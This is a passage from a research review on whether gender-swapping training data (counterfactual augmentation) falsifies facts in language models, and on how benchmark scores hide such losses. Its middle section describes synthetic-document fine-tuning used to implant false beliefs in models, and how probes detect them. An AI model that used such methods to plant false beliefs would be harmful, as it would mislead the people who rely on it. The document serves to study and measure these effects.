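Krestnikov did not test gender swapping, so its place in this scheme is an inference from how the swapping programs work. A word list applies the same short set of replacements to every sentence, so each true sentence has exactly one false counterpart. Two-sided CDA also mixes the two versions one to one, as Krestnikov's main corpus did. If the result carries over, a model trained from scratch on such a corpus would not tend to discount the false half.

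In the closest test, Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov then trained models with up to 86 million parameters on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs. On 2,000 new pairs, each with a true and an altered version of a paragraph, the models gave the true one the higher probability in only 46 to 49 percent of cases, depending on model size. Replacing each name at random raised this to about 70 percent, but that is little evidence that the models favored true text, because random replacements vary so much that a model that only copied frequencies would favor the true paragraph in nearly every pair. The test is limited because the models were tiny by current standards and had no earlier knowledge of France or Japan.

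Not every rewriting method follows a rule so closely. Gupta and colleagues replaced surnames at random in their experiment on race, which scatters the errors. The trained rewriter that Qian and colleagues built might turn Queen Victoria into King Victor in one passage and King Jacob in another, making the false names inconsistent while the false gender stayed the same. Word lists also have gaps, so swapping can produce a sentence about a pregnant man that conflicts with the rest of the corpus, which a perfectly consistent rule would avoid. Krestnikov found limited evidence that such conflicts help a model favor correct answers. When problems included a cross-check that the false rule would fail, the 86-million-parameter model ranked the correct solution higher in 60.5 percent of pairs, up from 51.4 percent, though this pairwise score is the cruder measure.

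CDS swaps either every listed word in a document or none of them, which gives the model another kind of clue. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1 percent of the events were certainly false, but two false ones appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better if it tracks how reliable the current document is. The clustering is much stronger under CDS, since one "King Victoria" means that every other listed word in the document has changed too. A model might learn to treat swapped documents as a separate kind of text and keep the true version of a fact for ordinary ones. It is unknown whether models do this with swapped corpora, and many swapped documents contain nothing odd enough to identify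 them.

### What makes a false fact take hold

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a false fact spreads through a model's behaviour, since a model can name the wrong capital when asked and still not use that answer for anything else. The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen statement as true. Each of their 24 false facts started as a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact holds. A language model turned the description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture.

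One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Slocum and colleagues tested it in three ways:

- Use: they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the fact.
- Pressure: they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against it over four turns.
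- Internal activity: they trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then applied them to the implanted facts.

Most of the false facts passed the tests of whether the model would use them and maintain them under pressure. Those that failed were mainly absurd claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. The classifiers also labeled most implanted facts as true, although a classifier trained specifically to find implanted facts could detect all but the most plausible ones.

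Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. They started with documents that contradicted the invented world in places, stated the false fact vaguely and contained obvious leftovers like "[Name Here]". The model learned the fact much better when they removed the contradictions or stated the fact more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent. The false answers usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Making the documents more varied hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in other tasks.

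A one-off swap error is neither repeated consistently nor stated directly. The pronoun in "Onelki Garcia … she" implies that the pitcher is a woman, but the corpus contains no direct statement of this, and any unswapped article about him contradicts it. The model is therefore unlikely to acquire a false belief about Garcia. However, the corpus does repeat the pattern of a male name followed by "she" across thousands of different people. If such errors affect the model, an incoherent association between names and pronouns seems more likely than a set of false biographies.

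When a fact appears in many documents, one-sided CDA can repeat a false version of it in many wordings and with no contradiction. Every text about women gaining the vote in 1920, for example, would name men instead. But a finished model has usually been trained on many texts about such facts already, and Slocum and colleagues found that models learned a false fact less well when they had given it a lower probability beforehand. Well-known facts would therefore be falsified most often but also be the best protected. The facts most at risk may be moderately common ones, which appear often enough for the swapped text to repeat them but not often enough for the model to have learned them firmly.

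The models in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment absorbed the wrong capitals much less deeply than those in Slocum and colleagues' experiment absorbed their false facts. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight city cards, using only the model's answers to questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Although the models favoured the false capital almost every time in direct tests, the program picked it in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than with the matched controls. Slocum and colleagues may have implanted facts more deeply because they used varied documents, but a wrong capital for France is also the kind of absurd fact that they found hard to implant.

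Training on the false text also caused other errors in the game. With Gemma 2, a Google model, correct picks fell from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Many of the new errors were cities that the training text had never suggested. Some of the model's answers now fitted Paris and others fitted Berlin, and together they could point to a third city. Counting only the expected false answer would miss these errors.

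Correcting the facts afterwards did not always repair this. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After further training on the true statements, the model favoured the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons but still led to the right card in only 10.8 percent of games, no better than chance. A control model given the same correction but never trained on the false statements reached 88.4 percent. In another experiment, the training text contained both the false and the true statements, and accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent. One-sided swapping may be harder to undo than two-sided swapping, but the two experiments also differed in how they assigned the false capitals.

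Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap with real misinformation. They trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Of the model's 36 answers about the fires, 15 included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 from a model trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 included the figure 183, so a search for that exact number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

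A model can also learn to accept a false fact only when a label in the prompt states it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts. Unlike the swapped corpora described so far, each document was preceded by a label stating its fact. They then put a new false fact in the label and asked simple questions about it. The untrained model answered as if the fact were true, without citing the label, 9 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, the model did so 86 percent of the time, although it gave up the false fact more easily under pressure than models trained on a single fact. Each training step also had to change the model only slightly, because with larger steps the model began to assert the false facts without the label.

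### A meaningless phrase that models repeat

At least one well-documented text-processing error has reached commercial language models. It produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a scientific technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers listed by Google Scholar.

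Snoswell and colleagues had models continue excerpts from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers consider Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used to train many models, the most likely source.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" could lead a model to a wrong definition, since it puts "vegetative" where "scanning" belongs. Models also seem to have learned it from few examples, perhaps because other text so rarely follows the same preceding words. Rare phrases corrupted by a word list, such as "spinster's degree", could be learned the same way, though with two-sided CDA the correct phrase would still appear as often as the corrupted one. But the test shows only that models complete an excerpt with the phrase. They may be reciting a passage, and Snoswell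 and colleagues do not report asking them whether such a microscope exists.

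## General tests of models trained on gender-swapped text

Researchers who train a model on gender-swapped text usually check that it still works, mostly with general benchmarks built for other purposes. The scores tend to fall a little or not at all. Most of these results come from BERT, GPT-2 and similar models from 2018 to 2020, which are very small by current standards. Their exact scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests would have the same weaknesses with a newer model.

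### Filling in missing facts

The most direct evidence comes from LAMA, a test of how many facts a language model has stored. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built it from sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____". The model ranks all the words in a fixed vocabulary by how well they fill the gap. The sentences come from four collections, and *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) gives the sizes of the first three:

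- Google-RE has 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died.
- T-REx has 34,039 facts of 41 kinds from the public database Wikidata.
- ConceptNet has 11,458 pieces of common sense.
- SQuAD has 305 quiz questions turned into statements, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ____".

The usual score is Precision@k, the share of items for which the right answer is among the model's first k choices:

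P@k = (number of items with the right answer in the top k) / (number of items)

Petroni and colleagues compute this for each kind of fact and then average the results. Precision@10 is lenient because a model gets full credit even if it ranks Rome first and Florence ninth as Dante's birthplace. A correct answer can therefore fall from first to tenth without changing the score.

Xie and Lukasiewicz tested BERT and GPT-2 with LAMA after training both further on gender-swapped Wikipedia text. They applied two-sided CDA to the sentences that contained a gendered word and trained the models twice on a random fifth of the resulting text. Of their four training methods, full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, and the other three freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. Adapter tuning inserts small modules between the layers, prefix tuning adds trainable vectors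 inside each layer, and prompt tuning adds them only in front of the input. For BERT, adapter tuning added 304,320 weights to about 110 million frozen ones.

The table gives Precision@10 in percent.

| Model | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, original | 28.69 | 56.87 | 38.77 | 44.59 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.43 | 53.72 | 37.59 | 47.21 |
| Prefix tuning | 22.54 | 53.64 | 37.42 | 46.56 |
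| Prompt tuning | 23.19 | 53.59 | 36.58 | 46.89 |
| Adapter tuning | 21.97 | 51.65 | 36.47 | 44.26 |
| GPT-2, original | 10.88 | 31.10 | 19.01 | 17.48 |
| Full fine-tuning | 15.10 | 33.04 | 16.47 | 18.18 |
| Prefix tuning | 12.56 | 33.38 | 19.42 | 17.83 |
| Prompt tuning | 9.79 | 30.29 | 19.03 | 16.78 |
| Adapter tuning | 14.11 | 32.61 | 19.09 | 18.18 |

Xie and Lukasiewicz report reductions of 0 to 6.8 percent for the three methods that train few weights, and conclude that these methods largely preserve a model's knowledge. These figures are percentage points, so the relative losses can be larger. On Google-RE, for example, BERT with adapters fell from 28.69 to 21.97, a loss of nearly a quarter of its original score. Its Precision@1, which counts only the model's first choice, fell less, from 9.25 to 8.51.

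Of the 24 scores for those three methods, 11 are higher than the original model's, and nine of those 11 are for GPT-2. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the gains to the extra training on Wikipedia, which is full of facts. That would explain why GPT-2 gained more, since BERT had already been trained on Wikipedia and GPT-2 had not. The SQuAD results are weak evidence either way, because BERT's largest gain there is only eight questions.

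The big drop on Google-RE, the largest in the table, is hard to interpret. Xie and Lukasiewicz report a single run and had no matched control trained on unswapped Wikipedia, so the further training alone may have caused it. False statements are a doubtful explanation, because Google-RE covers only places and dates, which the swapping left true. If a program changes "he was born in Florence" to "she was born in Florence", the birthplace is still correct. For the same reason, a BERT that had learned to call Dante a woman would lose no points on Google-RE.

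Adapter tuning reduced BERT's preference for stereotyped sentences more than the other methods did, from 57.3 to 51.7 percent on a test where 50 means no preference. It also left BERT with the lowest score on three of the four fact collections. Adapters reduced GPT-2's preference the most on the same test, but its fact scores rose on all four collections. The two models therefore do not show a consistent trade-off between reducing bias and keeping factual knowledge.

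Xie and Lukasiewicz also trained models on text with swapped races and religions, but they ran LAMA only on the gender models. It would have been useful to test the race models too, because the word list for race includes continents. Swapping can turn "Africa" into "Europe", "America" or "Asia", which can falsify ordinary geography on a large scale.

### Predicting ordinary text

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens, then

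perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

Full fine-tuning on gender-swapped Wikipedia text raised GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia articles from 29.7 to 81.8. With methods that train few weights, it stayed between 30.6 and 35.3. Full fine-tuning raised BERT's perplexity, which researchers have to calculate slightly differently, only from 5.2 to 5.5.

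Most of the rise in perplexity to 81.8 probably has little to do with gender. Xie and Lukasiewicz had trained GPT-2 on single sentences but measured it on passages of almost a thousand tokens. When they repeated the training with swapped Wikipedia text in blocks of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose only to 56.5. When they also replaced Wikipedia with an imitation of GPT-2's original training text, it rose only to 38.3. All three experiments used swapped text, but the increase shrank from 52 points to about 9. Even those 9 points may come from the further training, since they again did no run on unswapped text.

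Perplexity is a poor guide to factual knowledge. The fully fine-tuned GPT-2 beat the original on three of the four LAMA collections despite its perplexity of 81.8. A model can also have low perplexity and still learn false facts. The false version of "In 1920 American women won the right to vote" differs by only one word, and perplexity averages over all the words in the test.

A third measure, the language modeling score from the StereoSet benchmark, is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one. Full fine-tuning lowered GPT-2's score only from 91.0 to 90.2. Parihar and colleagues found a much larger decline with ordinary CDA. Their models, trained on news commentary, needed 75 to 85 passes through the text to converge, while Xie and Lukasiewicz used two. The longer training may explain part of the difference, but the two sets of scores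 are not directly comparable, because GPT-2 scored lower in Parihar and colleagues' study even before fine-tuning.

| Language modeling score | Original | Ordinary CDA | Context-CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 79.87 | 68.41 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2 | 77.46 | 69.61 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA is the method in which Parihar and colleagues have a larger model rephrase the swapped sentences. They used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and added a filter that removes the sentences that the smaller model finds most uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, the researchers sample several rephrasings of a sentence, group those that imply one another, and add up the probabilities in each group:

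uncertainty ≈ −(1/|C|) · Σ log p(Cⱼ | sentence)

Here Cⱼ is a group of rephrasings with the same meaning and |C| is the number of terms in the average. The value is high when the model spreads its probability over many meanings. Discarding the top 30 percent gave the best results overall.

The method recovered most of the lost fluency and reduced the stereotype score on StereoSet slightly more than ordinary CDA did. But the filter selects for clear meaning, so it would probably pass a clear but false sentence such as "In 1920 American men won the right to vote." Llama might also have added invented details about the men's campaign before the filter was applied. Parihar and colleagues did not test recall of facts, though they suggest fact-checking the generated text as a future improvement. The newest model they tested was the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

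### Training on altered text from the start

Qian and colleagues trained FairBERTa from scratch on the output of their rewriter. Training from scratch on altered text might do more damage, because the model has no earlier knowledge to protect it. The altered passages replaced the originals, which kept the corpus the same size. However, the rewriter changed only one selected person or group in each 256-token passage, so much of the original information remained.

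They then compared FairBERTa with RoBERTa on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. These results are for the closely matched pair, each trained on 16 gigabytes of text.

| Task | RoBERTa | FairBERTa | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sentence acceptable English? | 59.81 | 62.81 | +3.00 |
| Is the review positive? | 93.92 | 92.66 | −1.26 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 89.87 | 88.37 | −1.50 |
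| Do two questions mean the same? | 91.17 | 91.22 | +0.05 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.92 | 72.75 | −0.17 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 91.89 | 92.13 | +0.24 |
| Average | 83.26 | 83.32 | +0.06 |

With 160 gigabytes of text, FairBERTa averaged 84.65 and RoBERTa 84.29, though that pair was less closely matched.

Qian and colleagues conclude that making the model fairer did not make it less accurate, which is well supported for language tasks. But all six tasks give the model the text it has to judge, and none requires it to recall facts such as who ruled Britain in 1850. A model that had wrongly learned that the ruler was King Victor could still recognise an ungrammatical sentence. Each task also begins with further training on labeled examples, which could repair some kinds of damage. The GLUE average also hardly reflects what a model has learned about gender.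 It changed by 0.06 points, while on a separate bias test the share of comparisons between gender terms in which the model treated the two significantly differently fell from 36.1 to 19.9 percent.

Webster and colleagues trained the large version of BERT from scratch on two-sided swapped Wikipedia and compared it with the published model. The retrained model scored 0.92 for matching pronouns to people, down from the published model's 0.93. Both models scored 0.89 for judging sentence similarity and 0.87 for recognising professions from biographies. ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, lost 0.01 on each of the three tasks.

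They also froze more and more of the models' layers, up to 23 of the 24, before training on the similarity task, which left that training very little room to repair any damage from the swapped text. The BERT trained on swapped text remained as accurate as the published BERT throughout, so what it had learned about sentence meaning was already usable. *Pythia* (2023), which presents a family of next-word prediction models built for studying training, reports that swapping gendered pronouns during training caused no major drop on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage.

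These results are good evidence against swapping doing widespread harm. If thousands of sentences like "Onelki Garcia … she" had made a model generally worse at grammar or at following who did what, these tests would probably have shown it. The LAMA results also suggest that a model could still recall most of the facts it could recall before. This is plausible because a sentence about the capital of Japan contains no gendered word and stays unchanged, and a biography keeps its places and dates in both copies.

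Other kinds of further training have had similar results. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after common kinds of additional training, such as training to follow instructions or to write code. It mostly found low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had suggested, and larger models generally forgot less. The exceptions included questions about culture and general knowledge, where models forgot more.

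### How an average hides losses

Harmon and colleagues argue that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count gains and losses separately instead of averaging them.

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) shows how much gains and losses can cancel out in a model's overall accuracy. Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, was trained on 256 medical exam questions and then given four unrelated tests. On average, 3.56 percent of its answers became wrong and 3.61 percent became right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. Averaging over several tests can also hide a large drop on one of them. In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model learned a new task while its average on the four tests fell by 3 points, but its score on one test fell by almost 20 points. The model also lost about 18 percent of the answers it used to get right.

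Neither experiment used swapped text, but GPT-2's rise from 10.88 to 15.10 on Google-RE could hide the same pattern of losing some facts while gaining others. Xie and Lukasiewicz published only averages, so their table doesn't show how many facts GPT-2 lost.

Some of the changes are luck. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, a quarter of its answers will go from right to wrong although it has forgotten nothing. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such accidental losses as

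(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

where a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after it. They subtract this from the losses they observe. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options.

The problem is worse for swapped text, because few test questions concern facts that the swapping has falsified. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of them (2 percent) about such facts, and a model answers 600 correctly before training, including those 20. If it then gets all 20 wrong, its score falls from 60 to 58 percent. That would look like the minor loss that many papers report, although the model now misses every question about the falsified facts. If it also learns 25 new answers from the extra Wikipedia text, its score rises to 60.5 percent. With as many changed answers as in the Qwen3-4B experiment, about 70 in 1,000, chance alone could easily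 move the score by 1.5 points in either direction. The 2 percent share is invented, and for Google-RE, which covers places and dates, it must be close to zero.

*Rewriting History* describes a method that combines a matched control with a comparison of individual answers. The researchers start from a checkpoint saved partway through a model's training and repeat the next stretch with the same documents in the same order, changing only the documents they think matter. They can then compare the retrained model with the original on chosen questions, such as those the original had just learned to answer.

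A general test can miss a loss that a more specific test detects. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) tested models in Japanese with prompts designed to reduce bias. When the prompts lowered bias scores, they also tended to lower accuracy on questions about Japanese culture, where the appropriate answer can depend on things like a person's gender. The prompts that reduced bias more also reduced accuracy more. Accuracy on a general test of common sense mostly stayed about the same. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so the models had not lost any knowledge.

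## Tests of the knowledge that swapping puts at risk

Gender swapping falsifies some facts but leaves most unchanged, so a good test of the damage has to cover the facts it falsifies. Since 2023, several teams have built tests that come closer to doing this. They focus on factual gender, meaning gender set by a word's meaning or the context, as in "mother" or "Queen Victoria". A model should keep those distinctions after it has stopped guessing that a nurse is a woman. Swapping looks worse on these tests than on the general ones, but two of the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

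### Two scores that pull in opposite directions

*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) presents a test of 2,506 sentences, about three quarters of them from Wikipedia and the rest from Reddit. Each sentence has a gap where a gendered word belongs. In the 984 gender-specific sentences, the context reveals the gender, as in "____ gave birth to a daughter". The other 1,522 are gender-neutral and give no such clue, as in "____ was an advisory editor" of a journal from 1958. A good model should clearly favour one gender in the first group and neither in the second.

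For each sentence, the test takes the most probable masculine word and the most probable feminine word from a fixed list and measures the gap between them:

gap = |P(masculine word) − P(feminine word)|

The gender-specific score is the average gap over the gender-specific sentences. The gender-neutral score is 1 minus the average gap over the gender-neutral sentences. Both are usually multiplied by 100. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

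combined = 2 × specific × neutral / (specific + neutral)

A model that never favours a gender scores 100 on the neutral sentences, 0 on the specific ones and 0 overall. A human annotator scored 93.85.

BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT, began with a specific score of 58.02 and a neutral score of 63.91. After further training with CDA, the specific score was 34.05 and the neutral score 86.44:

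before: 2 × 58.02 × 63.91 / 121.93 = 60.82

after: 2 × 34.05 × 86.44 / 120.49 = 48.85

As intended, CDA shrank the average gap in sentences without any clue to gender, from 36 points to less than 14. But it also shrank the gap by about two fifths in sentences where the gender was clear. How harmful this looks overall depends on how the two scores are averaged. Their ordinary average hardly changes, from 60.97 to 60.25, and the combined score falls by 12 points only because it is a harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance. The fall in the specific score is more informative, and it occurred in all four models that Zakizadeh and colleagues tested with CDA.

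| Model | Specific score, before and after CDA | Neutral score, before and after | Combined score, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 58.02, 34.05 | 63.91, 86.44 | 60.82, 48.85 |
| BERT-large | 64.83, 44.34 | 58.70, 84.26 | 61.61, 58.11 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.99, 32.77 | 73.38, 82.58 | 64.78, 46.92 |
| ALBERT-large | 43.19, 26.38 | 90.71, 93.04 | 58.51, 41.10 |

Webster and colleagues released the CDA version of BERT-large, so it is probably the same model that did about as well as the original on their own tests. On DiFair, however, its specific score was almost a third lower than the original's.

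One of Zakizadeh and colleagues' other methods comes close to a matched control, though they did not intend it as one. It continues training on ordinary text with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. For BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, they trained both the CDA version and the dropout version on a tenth of Wikipedia. Dropout lowered the specific score only to 55.17 for BERT-base and 57.27 for RoBERTa-base, so the swapping probably caused most of the fall after CDA. The comparison isn't exact, because the CDA corpus also contained the swapped copies and dropout can have erratic effects. In BERT-large, dropout reduced the specific score to 19.70, which Zakizadeh and colleagues attribute partly to chance in the training.

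Freezing the original weights did not prevent the loss. When only small added modules were trained on the swapped text, BERT-base scored 34.32 on the specific sentences, almost the same as with full training. Xie and Lukasiewicz had concluded from the LAMA fact test that this kind of training largely preserves knowledge, but LAMA hardly tests knowledge about gender.

### Lost knowledge or lower confidence

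A weakness of DiFair is that its formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so it ignores which gender the model favors. A model that is nearly certain that "The lady made ____ Spurs debut" needs "his" scores as high as one that is nearly certain of "her".

Three invented models show how much a specific score of 34 leaves open:

- The first gives the right gender 65 percent and the wrong one 31 percent in every sentence. It always prefers the right answer.
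- The second is certain and correct in 34 percent of the sentences and evenly split in the others. If it has to choose, it gets about a third of all sentences wrong.
- The third gives the wrong gender 65 percent and the right one 31 percent in every sentence. It is always wrong.

Only the first model has kept its knowledge in any useful sense. The third is unlikely after two-sided CDA, which tends to produce ties, but one-sided CDA could push a model toward it. A model that had thoroughly learned that Queen Victoria was a man could score well on DiFair.

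Zakizadeh and colleagues believe the models became less confident but could still choose suitable words. They checked how often a model's top choices for the gender-specific sentences included a word of either gender. For BERT-base, CDA reduced the share of sentences with a gendered word in first place from 80.0 to 71.1 percent, but the share with one in the top ten fell only from 98.1 to 96.8 percent. So the model could still identify that the gap needed a word like "he" or "she". But this check also accepts either gender, so it can't distinguish the first invented model from the third.

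More can be learned from the kind of clue that reveals the gender. Zakizadeh and colleagues report the specific score for five kinds, here for BERT-base. (The totals behind this table differ from those above by less than 0.1 points.)

| What reveals the gender | Example | Before | After CDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another pronoun | "In ____ lecture in 1949", followed by "she proposed" | 62.67 | 50.80 |
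| A gendered noun | "The lady made ____ Spurs debut" | 53.82 | 27.17 |
| A first name | a son of Oliver and grandson of Liam | 54.54 | 31.05 |
| History or other context | "the original Dutch spelling of ____ name", about Martin Van Buren | 64.13 | 32.17 |
| Biology | "____ gave birth to a daughter" | 53.97 | 30.85 |

One could predict some of this pattern by counting sentences in a swapped corpus. If a program swaps "she" and "her" together, a model can still learn that they go together. But the program breaks the link between Martin Van Buren and "his", because it changes the pronoun but not the name. It also makes "he gave birth" as common as "she gave birth". As expected, pronoun clues lost about a fifth of their effect, while clues from names, biology and history lost between two fifths and a half. Pronoun clues also lost the least in the other three models.

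False statements in the swapped text can't fully explain the drop in scores for nouns. "Lady" and "her" are both on the usual lists, so a swapped copy says "the gentleman … his" and the pairing stays intact. Yet the score for nouns fell by half in BERT-base and by 25 to 55 percent in the other models. The training may also have lowered the models' confidence in predicting gendered words in general, even where the text gives a reliable clue. Zakizadeh and colleagues interpret the drop as this kind of loss of confidence, which further training on ordinary text might undo. Loss of knowledge is more plausible for a name such as Martin Van Buren, where the swapped text directly contradicts the fact.

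### A link between dates and gender

CDA also removed an association that Zakizadeh and colleagues consider spurious. They varied the dates in 452 sentences, going back as far as 500 years. In most of the original models, the neutral score fell as the dates got older. A sentence about an unnamed person in 1650, with no clue to gender, made the model favour one gender more strongly than the same sentence about someone in 2010. CDA and the small modules trained on swapped text largely removed this effect, but dropout did not.

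A year doesn't determine anyone's gender, so in that sense the link was false and removing it was an improvement. Swapping can therefore correct errors as well as introduce them. But the link presumably came from a real pattern, since books and encyclopedias that discuss the seventeenth century are mostly about men. A model would need to have learned that pattern to answer whether men or women wrote most of the surviving books from 1650.

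### Counting changed answers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, approached the problem through common knowledge about groups. They had GPT-4 write short facts that a fair model should keep, and student annotators checked them. Examples from the resulting benchmark, BiaScope, are that a countess is somebody's mom, that daughters inherit an X chromosome from each parent, and that females tend to live longer. The retention score is the share of these items on which the model gives the same answer before and after debiasing:

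retention = (items with an unchanged answer) / (all items)

BERT retained 75 percent of its answers about gender after CDA. The table compares this with other methods and also gives StereoSet stereotype scores, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. ROME and MEMIT edit single facts in a model's weights.

| Method | Stereotype score | Answers unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original BERT | 60.28 | 100% |
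| CDA | 59.61 | 75.00% |
| Dropout | 60.68 | 87.50% |
| ROME | 60.02 | 97.22% |
| MEMIT | 59.64 | 93.75% |
| FAST | 51.16 | 95.83% |

CDA did poorly here because it changed a quarter of the answers and barely reduced the preference for stereotypes. But the retention score measures agreement with the original model, whether or not that model's answers were true. If the original BERT answered that fathers give birth and CDA corrected this, the score would fall, while an error shared by both versions would not lower it. ROME and MEMIT scored high, but they left the stereotype score almost unchanged, and a method that does nothing would score 100.

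The test also seems to be very small. Nearly all of BERT's gender scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests about 48 items. If so, CDA changed 12 answers, and the 95 percent interval for the 75 percent figure runs from about 61 to 85 percent. Dropout, which involves no swapped text, changed six answers, so some of the changes after CDA may have come from further training rather than swapping, and the difference of six could easily be chance. The GPT-2 results make this more likely. GPT-2 kept 67.86 percent of its answers after CDA and 71 percent after dropout, a difference of about one answer if that version of the test had 28 items, as the scores suggest. BiaScope tests the right kind of fact, but it provides much weaker evidence against swapping than DiFair does.

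Chen and colleagues also report a GLUE average of 62.77 for the CDA model against 79.24 for the original BERT. This gap is larger than the small differences in earlier work, and it probably reflects failed training runs rather than damage from swapped text. Their dropout model got exactly the same scores as the CDA model on four of the nine tasks, including a near-zero 2.07 for judging grammar.

### Correcting one stereotype at a time

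The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, FAST, leaves the training text alone. It first looks for the layer of the model that contributes most to stereotyped predictions. To find it, the researchers give the model a prompt about "mom", then the same prompt about "dad", and restore the internal activity from the first run one layer at a time. The layer whose restoration brings back most of the original prediction is the one they modify. There they insert a small extra network and train only that, with three goals:

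loss = bias + 40 × change on the same prompts + 0.1 × change on simple prompts

The first term is the difference between the probabilities of a stereotyped statement and its counterpart, such as "the mother takes care of the child" and "the father takes care of the child". The second penalises any other change in the model's predictions for those prompts. The third does the same for bare prompts such as "Mom is ____", to preserve what the model has learned about each group.

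FAST brought BERT's stereotype score down to 51.16 and kept 95.83 percent of its answers. When Chen and colleagues dropped the two penalties and trained with the first term alone, the model kept only 52.38 percent, fewer than after CDA. Training a model to treat two groups as equal can evidently damage it even if nobody adds a false sentence about Queen Victoria to its corpus. Training only the added network also mattered, since training all of BERT's weights with the same goals left just 54.17 percent of the answers unchanged.

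FAST's advantage over CDA is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues took the training stereotypes from the same collections they used to measure bias, although FAST also did well on paraphrased versions. It retained less in larger models, with 78.57 percent for Llama 2 at seven billion parameters. It also needs a list of stereotypes and can correct only those, whereas CDA needs a list of words and affects every sentence that contains one.

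### Shared machinery for facts and stereotypes

Research on the internal workings of models suggests why a method aimed at "nurse" would weaken "lady". Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, compared how models complete factual sentences such as "The sister is nice, isn't ____" and stereotyped ones such as "The nurse is nice, isn't ____". Unlike DiFair, their test has an expected answer for each sentence. They divide the probability among that word, its counterpart for the other gender, and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

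Veloso and Schütze looked for the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contribute most to stereotyped predictions. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer, with one activation value for each position in the text. To score each neuron, they raised its activation step by step from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the expected word. They then silenced the 50 highest-scoring neurons by setting their activations to zero.

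| Share of probability | Stereotyped sentences, before and after | Factual sentences, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gender | 67.66%, 47.03% | 91.49%, 79.86% |
| Other gender | 28.90%, 23.81% | 7.17%, 12.38% |
| Neutral word | 3.43%, 29.16% | 1.33%, 7.77% |

The silencing weakened stereotypes more than facts, but it still caused factual errors, not just lower confidence in the right answers. Before the change, the model ranked the right gender first in every factual sentence. Afterwards, it ranked the wrong gender first in 5.5 percent of them and the neutral word first in another 5 percent.

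Silencing 50 random neurons had no effect, so the damage is specific to the chosen ones. Veloso and Schütze tried to avoid this damage by selecting neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped predictions and for no others. Silencing those neurons left both the facts and the stereotypes intact, so at least with this method, there was no separate set of stereotype neurons to remove.

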